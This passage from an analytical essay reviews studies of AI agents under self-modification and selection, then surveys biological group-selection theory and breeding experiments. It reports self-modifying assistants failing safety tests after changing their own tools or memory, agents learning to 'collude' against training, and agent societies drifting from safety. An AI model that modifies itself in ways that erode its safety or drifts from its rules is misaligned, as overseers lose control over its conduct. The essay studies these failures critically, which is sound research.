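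Skipping the tool was hardly rule-breaking, though. The prompt instructed the agent to maximise its reward and let it choose either method, describing the tool only as "preferred" for complex problems or when confidence was low. The reward may even have favoured skipping it. According to the study's description, a correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, so the tool was worth its extra cost if it raised the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points. But Han and colleagues' sample prompt, which contains an olympiad-style problem, gives the reward for a correct answer as 1.2. With that reward, the tool would have to raise the chance by 42 points.

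The experiment is better evidence about trained habits than about compliance with rules. A few easy problems were enough to weaken a habit trained into the agent's weights, and the habit stayed weaker on problems where this lowered accuracy. A test of compliance would state a firm requirement, such as "run every calculation through the tool", and then repeat the same rounds.

Han and colleagues also tested whether experience could undo training in a group of agents. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B each decided whether to "collude". If the number who did reached a threshold, everyone's capital grew by 20 per cent. Otherwise, the colluders lost 20 per cent and the others kept what they had. With a threshold of four, the untrained model colluded in 76.8 per cent of decisions. Training against collusion cut this to 57.1 per cent with DPO and 35.7 per cent with GRPO. The agents then saw everyone's choices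 and the results, and collusion rose again over three rounds.

The threshold determined whether agents learned from the first round to collude or to avoid it. If each agent independently colluded 36 per cent of the time, a group of eight would reach a threshold of two in 84 per cent of games, four in 31 per cent and six in 3 per cent. Colluding looked safe after an early success and costly after an early failure, so it rose at thresholds of two and four but usually fell at six and eight, often almost to zero. In one game at a threshold of four, the number of GRPO-trained agents colluding went from five to seven to all eight. This differs from copying better-paid peers, because after a success colluders and non-colluders had all gained the same percentage.

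"Collusion" is a misleading name for what the agents did. The prompt asked them whether to invest in a shared public pool. Investing broke no rule and had no victim, and a successful investment made everyone richer. In this report's terms, the agents were learning to cooperate despite a trained reluctance to do so. The result shows that shared experience can overcome that reluctance, but not whether it would lead agents to disregard an explicit rule.

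Training had a more lasting effect in a third test. Groups of agents bargained over quantities such as a noise limit, with some assigned to argue for a higher number and others for a lower one. Over six rounds, the untrained Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their roles. The model that Han and colleagues had trained with DPO to keep to its role made few such proposals throughout.

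### Failures found by searching

SEABench comes closer than the earlier studies to testing rules. Das and colleagues gave a personal assistant access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records, and wrote 48 sequences of ten tasks. During the first five tasks of a sequence, the assistant could change either its controller files, its memory procedures or its tools. It received feedback on whether it had completed each task, but none on safety. The researchers then switched off self-modification and gave the assistant five tasks that tested safety. A paired assistant that had never changed itself attempted the same five tasks, which provided a comparison that the earlier studies mostly lack.

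There were 720 safety tests across three models. The self-modifying assistants completed 47.2 per cent of the tasks, against 35.7 per cent for the paired assistants, which did not modify themselves. The self-modifying assistants failed on safety in 316 tests (43.9 per cent), while the paired assistants had no safety failures. Failures were most common after changes to tools (55.8 per cent), compared with 38.8 per cent after changes to controller files and 37.1 per cent after changes to memory.

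Das and colleagues began with tests that the unchanged assistant had passed. A program then rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version on which the changed assistant failed and the unchanged one stayed safe. Because the tests were selected this way, the 44 per cent figure does not measure how often self-modification makes an assistant unsafe, and the unchanged assistant's score of zero is largely a product of the search. The search may also explain why the dinner request asked so insistently for private details. The purpose of the search was to establish that such failures exist and to find out how they arise.

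Das and colleagues also report results for every version of the tests that the search tried, including those it rejected. The changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24 per cent). This gap of 8 percentage points is much smaller than the 44-point gap. Only the changed assistant failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one failed in 242. Even these figures don't measure how often the assistants would fail in ordinary use, because the program was writing tests to widen the gap. To estimate that, researchers would have to fix a representative set of tasks in advance and run both assistants on all of them.

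The paired design supports a causal claim about these runs, because one assistant had changed itself and the other had not. It can't show which of several changes caused a failure. Das and colleagues note that they would need a copy of the changed assistant with only the suspect change removed to show that.

### Must an isolated society lose its safety?

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much stronger claim that no society of agents can keep evolving, remain completely isolated and keep its safety constant all at once. They take their examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their argument has four steps.

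1. Let *π*\* be the outputs an ideally safe system would produce, with the right probability for each. Safety declines as the society's own outputs diverge from *π*\*.
2. In each round the agents produce *N* samples, perhaps filtering them by their own criteria, and then train only on those samples. Isolation means that the next state Θₜ₊₁ depends on the current state Θₜ and on no further information about *π*\*.
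3. By a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality, the information that the society holds about *π*\* cannot then increase: *I*(*π*\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*π*\*; Θₜ).
4. Rare safe behaviour will sometimes be missing from the samples. If its probability is 1/*N*, it is absent from about 37 per cent of rounds. With nothing in the training data to maintain it, it fades, and the society moves away from *π*\*.

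The third step shows that safety information can't rise, but not that it must fall. A society that kept a frozen copy of its original, safe model would satisfy the isolation condition and lose no information. Wang and colleagues' model excludes such a copy because every agent learns only from the latest samples. Yet one remedy they propose is to compare the agents regularly with the original model and roll them back if they have drifted too far, which needs no information beyond what the society had at the start.

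The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth step, where Wang and colleagues assume that when the samples contain nothing close to a given behaviour, its expected probability shrinks by a fixed proportion, apart from a small error term. They also start from a stage at which the society already produces some important kind of safe behaviour very rarely, and they do not prove that every isolated society reaches that stage.

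The assumption clearly holds for a system that copies the frequencies in its samples. Such a system loses any behaviour that is missing from one round. On average, gains in the rounds where the behaviour appears offset these losses, but a behaviour that has reached zero can't come back, just as a type lost to drift can't return without mutation. In language models, though, what is learned from one request affects how the model treats others. Practice at refusing fraud might preserve a model's refusal to write malware even if no sample mentions malware. Training on one task can also weaken behaviour on others. Shao and colleagues' models became less safe while training on harmless coding problems. The assumption is plausible for some systems, but a claim of impossibility requires it to hold for all of them.

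Wang and colleagues' experiments fit their theory but don't test its central claim. The researchers ran two kinds of self-evolving system on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds, one using reinforcement learning and the other using memory. Both became less truthful and easier to trick into answering harmful requests. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of answers under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it was already far from safe at the start. Neither system was compared with a version that received outside correction, so the results can't show that isolation caused the decline. The Moltbook examples are individual conversations chosen by the researchers. In one, labelled a "collusion attack", some agents advise others not to use a leaked API key (a code that gives programs access to OpenAI's models) and recommend replacing it.

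A frozen copy can preserve an original standard, but it can't show that the standard was wrong or answer a question that depends on facts it doesn't have. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference in a scientific paper. A real reference and an invented one can look alike, so checkers that read only the paper can't tell them apart, however many there are, and someone has to search the literature. Similarly, an agent's logs may record that a supplier had a valid certificate when only the issuing office could confirm it.

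Outside checks also stop errors from accumulating. If each step of a task is correct with probability *p*, given that the earlier steps were, all *L* steps are correct with probability *p*ᴸ. To keep this above a target *τ*, Li and colleagues place checks at most ln *τ* / ln *p* steps apart, rounded down. With *p* at 95 per cent and a target of 50 per cent, that means a check every 13 steps. Over 100 steps without checks, the chance of making no error could be as low as 0.6 per cent. With eight checks that each correct 99 per cent of the errors reaching them, the chance that any error gets past a check is at most 3.8 per cent. If compliance with a rule fell by 1 per cent per round, keeping it above 90 per cent would require a check every ten rounds by the same formula.

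Outside feedback helps maintain a rule only if it depends on whether the agent followed that rule. The assistants in SEABench received feedback on every task, and the refund agent received ratings from simulated customers, so neither was isolated in Wang and colleagues' sense. But in both cases the feedback rewarded the change that led the agent to misbehave. Adding compliance to the fitness score is meant to make the feedback depend on rule-following.

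## How selection within groups and between groups adds up

Within any one group, agents that break a costly rule outscore those that follow it, but groups with many rule-followers often outscore groups with few. Willis and colleagues attributed the better results of small groups in their simulation of 512 users to this second effect. Judging such a claim requires adding the two effects. The population geneticist George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that does this exactly.

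### The Price equation at two levels

Let *z* be 1 for an agent that follows the rule and 0 for one that breaks it, so that the average of *z* is *p*, the share of followers. Let *w* be an agent's fitness, with average *w̄*, and suppose that each agent leaves copies in proportion to *w*. The followers' share of the next round is then the average of *wz* divided by *w̄*. Subtracting the old share and multiplying through by *w̄* gives

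*w̄* Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *z*).

The covariance on the right is positive if followers score above the average and negative if they score below it. When agents belong to groups, it splits into two parts. Write *W* for a group's average fitness and *P* for its share of followers. Then

*w̄* Δ*p* = Cov(*W*, *P*) + the average, over groups, of Cov(*w*, *z*) inside each group.

The between-group term measures how much groups with more followers tend to outscore other groups. The within-group term measures how much followers outscore breakers in their own group, and it is negative when following the rule lowers the follower's own score. Dividing the sum of the two terms by average fitness gives the change in the share of followers.

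### Two groups of ten

In one example, twenty agents are split into two groups of ten, one with eight followers and the other with two. They play the public goods game once, and their payoffs are their fitness. With a multiplier *k* of 2, followers earn 1.6 and breakers 2.6 in the first group, while followers earn 0.4 and breakers 1.4 in the second.

| | Followers before | Average payoff, *k* = 2 | Followers after, *k* = 2 | Average payoff, *k* = 3 | Followers after, *k* = 3 |
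|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 1.8 | 71.1% | 2.6 | 73.8% |
| Second group | 20% | 1.2 | 6.7% | 1.4 | 8.6% |
| All twenty agents | 50% | 1.5 | 45.3% | 2.0 | 51.0% |

At *k* = 2 the between-group term is 0.09 and the within-group term is −0.16. Dividing each by the average fitness of 1.5 gives a gain of 6 percentage points and a loss of 10.7, so the overall share of followers falls. At *k* = 3 the gain is 9 points and the loss is 8, so the overall share rises even though it falls inside both groups, a pattern statisticians call Simpson's paradox. This happens because the first group grows so much faster that copies of its members make up 65 per cent of the next round.

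The gain doesn't last if the two groups continue without mixing. At *k* = 3 the share of followers reaches 53.0 per cent after the second round, then falls to 50.6 after the third and 42.5 after the fourth. By the start of the fourth round the first group contains 90 per cent of all agents, so there is little competition between groups, and breakers are still gaining within the first group. Powers, Penn and Watson (2012), in *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups*, make the general point that groups have to mix before each one reaches its internal equilibrium. If every group ends up with only breakers, all groups are equally productive.

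Errors in copying can also cancel the gain. The equation above assumes that copies behave exactly as their parents did. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives the full version, which adds a term for changes between parent and copy. *The Price Equation* (2015) summarises the full version as "Evolution = Selection + Transmission Bias". Agents that rewrite themselves add to the transmission bias. If 1 per cent of the followers' copies lost the rule, the share of followers at *k* = 3 would rise only to 50.5 per cent, which would halve the gain from selection.

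A developer can change the share of followers without changing the payoffs, by changing how agents are copied. If the developer copies teams in proportion to their average score and gives every member the same number of copies, the within-group term disappears and the share rises to 56 per cent at *k* = 2 and 59 per cent at *k* = 3. If each team instead keeps ten places in the next round and the developer fills them according to individual scores, the between-group term disappears and the share falls to 39 per cent at *k* = 2 and 41 per cent at *k* = 3. This second procedure removes the only effect that favoured followers, though it can look like a fair way to keep a variety of teams.

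### A positive between-group term can mislead

Harré (*From Firms to Computation*, 2025) applies the two-level equation to companies that employ both people and AI agents, with separate within-group terms for the two. He chose the equation because it contains only covariances and so requires no assumptions about causes, though this also means it can't identify them.

Suppose following some rule earns each follower one extra unit and affects nobody else, so followers get 2 and breakers get 1. The two groups of ten then average 1.8 and 1.2, and the between-group term is 0.09, as in the public goods game at *k* = 2, even though no agent here helps or harms another. The first group does better only because more of its members earn the extra unit. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) warn that selection on individuals can produce differences between groups, so the between-group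 term does not always measure selection on groups.

The philosopher Samir Okasha has recommended a regression for this purpose, which Ellis (2013), in *Multi-Level Selection in Biology*, restates. It predicts an agent's fitness from its own trait and its group's trait:

*w* = *β*₁*z* + *β*₂*P* + a constant and an error.

In the public goods game, *β*₁ is −1 and *β*₂ is *k*, so an agent loses by contributing and gains from being among contributors. In the other example, *β*₁ is 1 and *β*₂ is 0. A developer whose agents include one team that outscores the rest could run this regression to see whether its members were helping each other or were just good on their own. Martins and Nomura add that the regression, too, identifies the right causes only if its terms match how the system works.

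### Hamilton's rule

In the public goods game the Price equation reduces to a short condition. Let *F* be the variance of *P* across groups divided by *p*(1 − *p*), which is the largest value that variance could have. *F* is 0 when every group has the same mix and 1 when each group is all followers or all breakers. With groups of equal size, followers gain ground if

*kF* > 1.

The two groups of ten have an *F* of 0.36, so *k* has to exceed 2.8 for the rule to spread. That is why the rule became less common when *k* was 2 and more common when *k* was 3.

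When groups form at random from a large population, *F* averages 1/*n*, and the condition becomes *k* > *n*. But when *k* exceeds *n*, a contributor gets back more than it puts in, so there is no social dilemma. If agents contribute regardless of what others do, and copying is roughly proportional to payoff, random grouping alone therefore can't sustain contributions that leave the contributor worse off. This is another reason to doubt that lucky groups explain the results of Willis and colleagues.

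The same inequality has another name in biology. In 1964 William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others can spread if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipients and *r* their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. A contributor in the public goods game pays 1 and produces *k* for its whole group, itself included. Setting *c* = 1, *b* = *k* and *r* = *F* turns Hamilton's rule into the condition above.

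Hamilton's rule can apply to AI agents even though they don't have siblings in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that Hamilton later replaced family relationship with a general correlation between helper and recipient. Kinship is one way for help to go mostly to other helpers. A developer could get the same effect by filling each team with copies of one agent, or by using a program to decide which agents train together.

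An example in the encyclopedia entry shows how strong this correlation, or assortment, may have to be. Two altruists who meet earn 11 each, and two selfish agents earn 5 each. In a mixed pair, the altruist gets nothing and the selfish agent gets 20. If pairs form at random, selfish agents always do better. In a population that is half altruists, altruists come out ahead only if each type meets its own kind more than about 77 per cent of the time.

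### Traulsen and Nowak's condition

Groups that stay together and occasionally split can do much better than groups that form at random each round. Traulsen and Nowak analysed such a population in 2006. It has *m* groups of up to *n* agents. At each step, one agent adds a copy of itself to its group, and agents with higher payoffs are more likely to do so. If this takes the group above *n*, the group usually loses a random member. Occasionally it splits in two instead, dividing its members at random, and another randomly chosen group disappears, which keeps the number of groups at *m*. Only individuals reproduce in this model, but groups of followers grow faster and so split more often.

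Selection favours followers if

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*,

where *c* is what following costs the agent and *b* is the total benefit to the rest of its group. The derivation assumes that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, that no agent changes groups, and that splits are rare enough for each group to become all followers or all breakers before it splits. The short formula also needs many large groups. "Favours" has a modest meaning here. A lone follower among 511 breakers would take over 1 time in 512 if payoffs had no effect, and the condition says only that its chances are better than that.

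With 512 agents, the benefit has to be about 1.03 times the cost in groups of 4 and 9 times the cost in groups of 64. *Group selection and kin selection* (Lehmann, Keller and colleagues, 2007) derives the full formula by a different method. When nobody migrates, the full formula replaces *m* with *m* − 2, which barely changes the threshold with 128 groups but raises it from 9 to 11.7 with eight.

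| Group size | Number of groups | Threshold by the short formula | Threshold by the full formula | Threshold if weak groups disappear more often | *b*/*c* in the public goods game, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 3.00 |
| 16 | 32 | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.26 | 2.14 |
| 64 | 8 | 9.00 | 11.67 | 5.92 | 2.03 |

In the last column, *c* is the breaker's gain, 1 − *k*/*n*, and *b* is the total the others receive, *k*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With *k* = 2, selection in this model would favour contributors in groups of 4 and 16 but not in groups of 64. For groups of 64, *k* would have to exceed 10.

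The simulation by Willis and colleagues showed a similar contrast between small and large groups, but this model can't explain it, because the simulated groups never split or disappeared.

### What moves the threshold

A single follower has to take over its own group before that group can spread, and breakers outscore it throughout. A larger group gives selection more chances to remove the follower. Having more groups lengthens the later contest between groups, which gives the better groups' advantage more time to take effect. With a fixed total of 512 agents, halving the group size also doubles the number of groups, so the ratio of group size to number of groups, *n*/*m*, falls to a quarter of its previous value.

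**Migration.** Movement of agents between groups raises the threshold by roughly the number of moves per split. With three moves per split, the threshold in groups of 4 rises from 1.03 to about 4, which is higher than the public goods game reaches at *k* = 2. Even occasional moves greatly weaken rule-following, because one breaker that enters a group of followers can take it over.

**Removal.** Traulsen and Nowak's model deletes groups at random. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (Böttcher and Nagler, 2016) instead makes a group's chance of disappearing inversely proportional to its fitness. This roughly halves the amount by which the threshold exceeds 1, as the table shows, and makes migration less harmful. With three moves per split in groups of 4, the threshold is about 2.5, and selection favours contributors again. A developer who already ranks teams to decide which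 to copy can easily use the same ranking to decide which to delete.

**Where the competition takes place.** Lehmann and colleagues also found a condition of the same form for a population in which all adults breed at once and then die. They conclude that the details of life inside a group matter little, as long as groups compete strictly with other groups. When individuals compete with their neighbours, an agent that helps a neighbour also creates a rival for its own relatives, and in one standard model this completely cancels the benefit of helping. Reserving ten places for each team has much the same effect.

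**Splitting and reshuffling.** Suppose the developer of the two groups of ten deletes the weaker team and copies the stronger one whole. The share of followers jumps from 50 to 80 per cent in one round and then stops rising, because the two teams are now identical. To make further progress, the developer has to make them differ again. Randomly shuffling the 16 followers and 4 breakers into two new teams gives one team more followers than the other about 58 per cent of the time. Splitting a team so that similar agents stay together would create a difference more reliably. A random shuffle produces less difference between large teams, which is why Powers and colleagues describe random grouping as effective only for small groups. But they found that it works for much larger groups if selfish agents don't completely drive out cooperative ones, since a type that survives inside groups can still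 be unevenly distributed when new groups form.

### The shadow of lower-level selection

Even very strong competition between groups may leave a population short of its best result. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) models many large groups. The share of followers keeps falling inside each group, while groups copy the composition of better-scoring groups. *λ* is the strength of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

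Followers survive in the long run only if *λ* exceeds

*λ*\* = *θ* × (a breaker's advantage in a group of followers) / (average payoff in a group of followers − average payoff in a group of breakers).

The number *θ* is larger if few groups start close to full compliance. It equals 1 if the starting groups are spread evenly from no followers to all followers.

In the public goods game, a breaker's advantage is 1, a group of followers averages *k*, and a group of breakers averages 1. With *k* = 2 and *θ* = 1, followers persist only if competition between groups is stronger than competition within them. Above that threshold, the long-run average payoff is 2 − 1/*λ*, which approaches the best possible payoff of 2 as competition between groups strengthens. It is 1.5 when *λ* is 2 and 1.9 when *λ* is 10.

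In some games, though, a group does best with a mixture of helpers and non-helpers. Suppose that helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, but that two agents who help each other each lose a further 1.5 because they duplicate work. A group's average payoff is 0.5 if everyone helps and 0.67, the highest possible average, if two thirds do. By Cooney and colleagues' formula, the population can never average more than 0.5 in the long run, however strong the competition between groups. As that competition grows without limit, the groups settle at one third helpers, half the ideal share, where the average is also 0.5.

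Cooney and colleagues call this the shadow of lower-level selection. The share of helpers falls in every group, and nothing inside a group raises it again. A group with the ideal mixture therefore soon has too few helpers, and only groups with more helpers can replace it. In the long run the population descends from groups that began near full compliance, and the payoff of such groups limits what it can achieve. Groups in the collective risk game also do best with a mixture, but the theorem doesn't cover that game because of its sudden jump at one half.

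A developer can avoid the shadow effect by removing selection within teams entirely, which is different from making it very weak. If teams pass on their exact composition, a team with two-thirds helpers keeps that proportion, and the developer can go on copying it.

The shadow also affects how much effort a rule should require. In another of Cooney and colleagues' games, an agent that exerts effort *e* alongside a partner exerting *ẽ* receives 10*ẽ* − *eẽ*. If all agents exert the same effort, they do best at 5, where each receives 25. Suppose breakers exert no effort and *λ* equals *θ*. A rule that requires an effort of 5 then does not survive, and the average payoff falls to zero. A rule that requires 2.5 survives and yields an average of 12.5. An agent gains less by breaking the easier rule, so weaker competition between groups is enough to sustain it.

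Assortment, where agents meet their own type with an extra probability *r*, also helps cooperation. If groups don't compete, *b*/*c* has to exceed 1/*r*, which is 4 when *r* is 0.25. Competition between groups with *λ* = *θ* lowers the threshold to 2 without assortment and to 1.6 with *r* = 0.25. Restricting each agent to a few neighbours on a network is less dependable, because it can support cooperation within a single group but make it harder to sustain when groups compete.

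### What biologists have argued about

Group selection got its bad name from the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards's 1962 argument that animals limit their own breeding for the good of their group. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams replied that biologists should not appeal to selection between groups when selection between individuals explains the same facts. The usual objection, which Richard Dawkins later called "subversion from within", is that a selfish mutant will sooner or later appear in any group of altruists and outbreed them. Individuals also reproduce much faster than groups do, which gives the mutant's descendants plenty of time to spread.

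John Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, put the objection into a model of mice living in haystacks. A single fertilised female founds each colony and brings four copies of a gene, two of her own and two from her mate. Each copy is either docile or aggressive. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022), a series sympathetic to group selection, objects especially to his assumption that if even one of the four copies was aggressive, the docile version disappeared before the mice left the haystack. This condition is severe because, with the two versions equally common and mating random, only 1 haystack in 16 would be purely docile. Each of those haystacks would have to send out 15 times as many mice as each of the others just to keep the docile version at half.

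Maynard Smith accepted Hamilton's theory, which also explains altruism. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled an evening in Oxford when he and three colleagues agreed that Wynne-Edwards's idea was "interesting but false" and Hamilton's was right. They coined the term "kin selection" to distinguish Hamilton's idea from Wynne-Edwards's.

The separation proved hard to maintain. From the 1970s, David Sloan Wilson developed models in which individuals spend part of their lives in temporary groups. In the 1990s, he and the philosopher Elliott Sober made a broad case for multilevel selection. Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner argued in 2007 that this newer group selection is mathematically the same as kin selection. Hamilton had noticed the connection in 1975.

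Traulsen and Nowak presented their model as group selection and challenged supporters of kin selection to derive its condition for when helping spreads. Lehmann and colleagues did, and got exactly the same inequality. In their account, relatedness inside a group equals 1, its highest possible value, because all members descend from a single ancestor by the time the group splits. They accepted the condition but concluded that calling group selection a separate mechanism "will only bring confusion".

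Some of the confusion comes from the term "group selection", which Okasha uses in two senses. In the first, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members, and biologists count the individuals of each type. The two groups of ten are an example. In the second, a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces, and biologists count groups. Copying a winning team whole is selection in this second sense. The distinction matters in practice because a team whose members are later placed in many other teams has succeeded only in the first sense. If its score depended on a particular combination of agents, that combination has not survived. Martins and Nomura note that some biologists doubt whether the two senses always describe separate processes.

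Researchers hold a range of views on whether group selection is equivalent to kin selection. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of models of group selection, 68 of which discussed the question. In 39 of these, the answer depended on the case. Another 14 accepted the mathematical equivalence but held that the two theories explain different things, 12 accepted the equivalence without such reservations, and 3 rejected it. One person did all the coding, and the search covered only papers about models, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but outright rejection is clearly rare in this literature.

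### Which disagreements matter to a developer

A developer can ignore the question of names. For the two groups of ten at *k* = 3, adding up the Price terms and calculating *kF* both lead to the prediction that the rule will become more common. The dispute over causes is more useful because it affects whether to keep a team together. Doing so serves no purpose if the team scores well because its members are individually strong, but if it scores well because they support each other, breaking it up could destroy what made it worth copying.

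The other part of the dispute was about how often the right conditions occur in nature. Maynard Smith's side held that selection between groups needs small groups, little migration, close relatives and frequent extinction of whole groups, and that animals seldom live this way. This may well be true of animals, but it is a weak objection to a training procedure, because a developer can choose the size of teams, forbid transfers, start each team from copies of one agent and delete the worst teams, much as breeders and roboticists have done in experiments. With identical teammates *F* is 1, and the rule "contribute" spreads whenever *k* exceeds 1.

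Rule-breaking can still spread within a team if its agents also compete with each other between rounds of team selection. For example, a team might start with nine followers and one breaker at *k* = 2, with members copied in proportion to their own payoffs. The breaker's descendants would make up 15 per cent of the team after one round of copying, 31 per cent after three and 59 per cent after five. A developer who compares teams only every fifth round would find most of the team already breaking the rule. Comparing teams every round, or freezing their membership between comparisons, prevents this.

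These measures help only rules that raise the team's score. If a rule protects outsiders but lowers the team's score, the between-group term is negative, and the same small, closed and closely related teams would lose the rule faster.

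## What happened when breeders and roboticists selected whole groups

Poultry breeders and roboticists can choose whether to select individuals or whole groups and then measure the result, which is seldom possible in nature. Their experiments recorded yield, survival or cooperation. The hens and robots had no rules to obey, so the results apply to rule-following only where a rule requires the same conduct that raises the group's score.

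### Hens kept or rejected by the cage

Laying hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes fatally, and egg producers have long trimmed beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir started a selection programme with a line of White Leghorns, hoping to breed birds that coped better with shared cages. He housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected the whole family on its cage's results. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, gives these annual figures:

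| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 days alive | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Surviving 348 days instead of 169 would have doubled the egg count even at the old laying rate. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, while the laying rate kept rising by about 4 per cent per generation.

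Muir also kept an unselected line in one-bird cages, where no hen could peck another. Its mortality in the sixth generation was 9.1 per cent, almost the same as the selected hens' mortality in shared cages, and he concluded that trimming the selected hens' beaks would not reduce deaths further. But this comparison doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages that year, so part of the fall from 68 per cent could have come from better husbandry or an unusually bad second generation.

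*Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which Muir and a colleague selected hens from a single base population, some by group and others individually. The group-selected hens had nearly perfect plumage and few or no deaths. The individually selected hens pulled out each other's feathers, died more often and laid fewer eggs per year, even though the breeders had been choosing good layers.

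### Why the best layer can be a bad choice

A hen's egg count depends on her own capacity to lay and on how her cage-mates treat her. If one hen drives the others away from the feed, she eats more and lays more, and they lay less. A breeder who ranks hens individually will breed from her. Her daughters are then caged with similarly aggressive hens, and they lose the part of her advantage that came from keeping her cage-mates off the feed.

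Geneticists call one animal's heritable influence on another's performance a social genetic effect. When cage-mates are unrelated and the breeder selects on individual performance, the expected gain per generation is proportional to

Var(*D*) + (*n* − 1) Cov(*D*, *S*),

where *n* is the number of birds in a cage, *D* is the effect of a bird's genes on its own performance, and *S* is their effect on each cage-mate. For the weight of Japanese quail at 43 days, Muir and colleagues put the variance at 24.6 and the covariance at −1.2, so genes that made a bird heavier tended to make its cage-mates lighter. In a cage of 16, the sum is 24.6 − 15 × 1.2, or 6.6. The harm to cage-mates cancels nearly three quarters of the expected gain. If birds affected each cage-mate just as strongly in larger cages, then in cages of 22 or more, breeding from the heaviest birds would make the average bird lighter.

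The covariance needn't be negative. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites evidence that selecting hens for egg production made them more aggressive, but also a study in which selecting poultry for juvenile weight reduced aggression. Hens that converted feed into eggs efficiently were less aggressive than inefficient ones, perhaps because fighting uses energy. Individual selection favours aggression when it raises the aggressor's own score, which a breeder can't assume.

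### What changes when cage-mates are related

When hens are housed with relatives, even individual records reflect some of the harm a hen's genes do to others. An aggressive hen caged with half-sisters is likely to have aggressive cage-mates, so she suffers from the same behaviour she inherited and her record is worse.

Muir and colleagues tested this with two lines of quail. In both, they kept 16 birds to a cage, fed them once a day from a small trough, and recorded a weight of zero for any bird that died before weighing. They chose parents individually in both lines, using the same standard method of estimating each bird's genetic merit from its own records and its relatives'. The lines differed only in that one was housed in families of birds with the same father, while in the other no two birds from the same family shared a cage.

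Housing birds with their families produced ten times the weight gain. The family-housed line gained 1.30 grams per "mini-generation", a fifth of a full generation, while the other line gained 0.13 grams, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the second half of the experiment, fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6 per cent of the family-housed birds and 8.5 per cent of the others, a modest difference.

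An earlier experiment on quail from the same population tried to deal with the problem by estimating each bird's effect on its cage-mates. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports that selection on direct effects alone produced no weight gain and increased deaths. Selection on an index that also included the estimated effects on cage-mates produced a gain of 0.52 grams per hatch, less than half of what family housing later achieved. Muir and colleagues note that such estimates are hard to make reliably. Credit assignment in AI teams is difficult in a similar way.

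Relatedness also affects how much weight a breeder has to put on the group's performance. In Muir and colleagues' calculations, a weight of 20 per cent on the group brings half-siblings close to the gain from pure group selection. Unrelated birds need about 80 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 20 per cent as near optimal whatever the composition of the group, which its own results contradict.)

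When breeders select whole families, few families contribute to the next generation. Inbreeding increases and useful gene variants disappear by chance, which limits later progress. Muir and colleagues therefore recommend choosing individual birds but rearing them in family groups.

### What a group passes on

The biologist Michael Wade selected whole groups of flour beetles in the 1970s. In *An Experimental Study of Group Selection* (1977), he founded each population with 16 adults and counted the adults 37 days later. He then founded new populations from the largest groups in one treatment and from the smallest in another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

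Much of the difference came from cannibalism. When a beetle larva eats an egg, it gains a meal but removes a potential member from the group. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* identifies this behaviour as the way population size evolved. Selection between groups could favour restraint even though individual larvae gained by eating eggs.

Wade formed the first groups at random, and *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that group selection still worked, while individual selection did not. This is consistent with the earlier result that random grouping can't sustain costly help, because Wade took the founders of each new population from a single old one. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, explains that keeping groups intact in this way lets differences between them build up over generations. Pooling the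 beetles from all the winning groups and redistributing them would have destroyed most of those differences each time.

A group can also pass on a combination that none of its members carries alone. Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together and selected whole communities for the population size or emigration rate of one species, and the communities responded. When he then separated the species, the differences between the selected lines vanished. When he paired each selected species with a beetle strain from outside the experiment, the response in emigration came back but the response in population size did not. The change in population size therefore required both selected species to be together.

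Selecting individuals for a trait that depends on their neighbours can move the trait in the wrong direction. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that selecting individual plants for large leaves led to smaller ones, and that selecting individual beetles for a high rate of emigration produced lines that emigrated less. In the plant experiment, Goodnight grew nine populations of 16 thale cress plants for each treatment. Under group selection, he founded the next generation from the three populations with the highest (or lowest) average leaf area, which was enough to produce a response.

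All twelve laboratory studies in Goodnight's 2005 list found a significant response to group selection. The list may overstate how reliably the method works, since researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments. The results also depended on how much the organisms could reproduce while their group was being scored. Hens don't breed during that period, and a flour beetle population has time for little more than one new generation in 37 days, while microbes can go through many.

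### Microbes that outgrow their group

In 2000, Swenson and colleagues selected whole microbial communities, propagating soil communities according to how well a test plant grew in them and water communities according to their acidity. Both kinds responded to selection, though later attempts by other researchers had mixed results.

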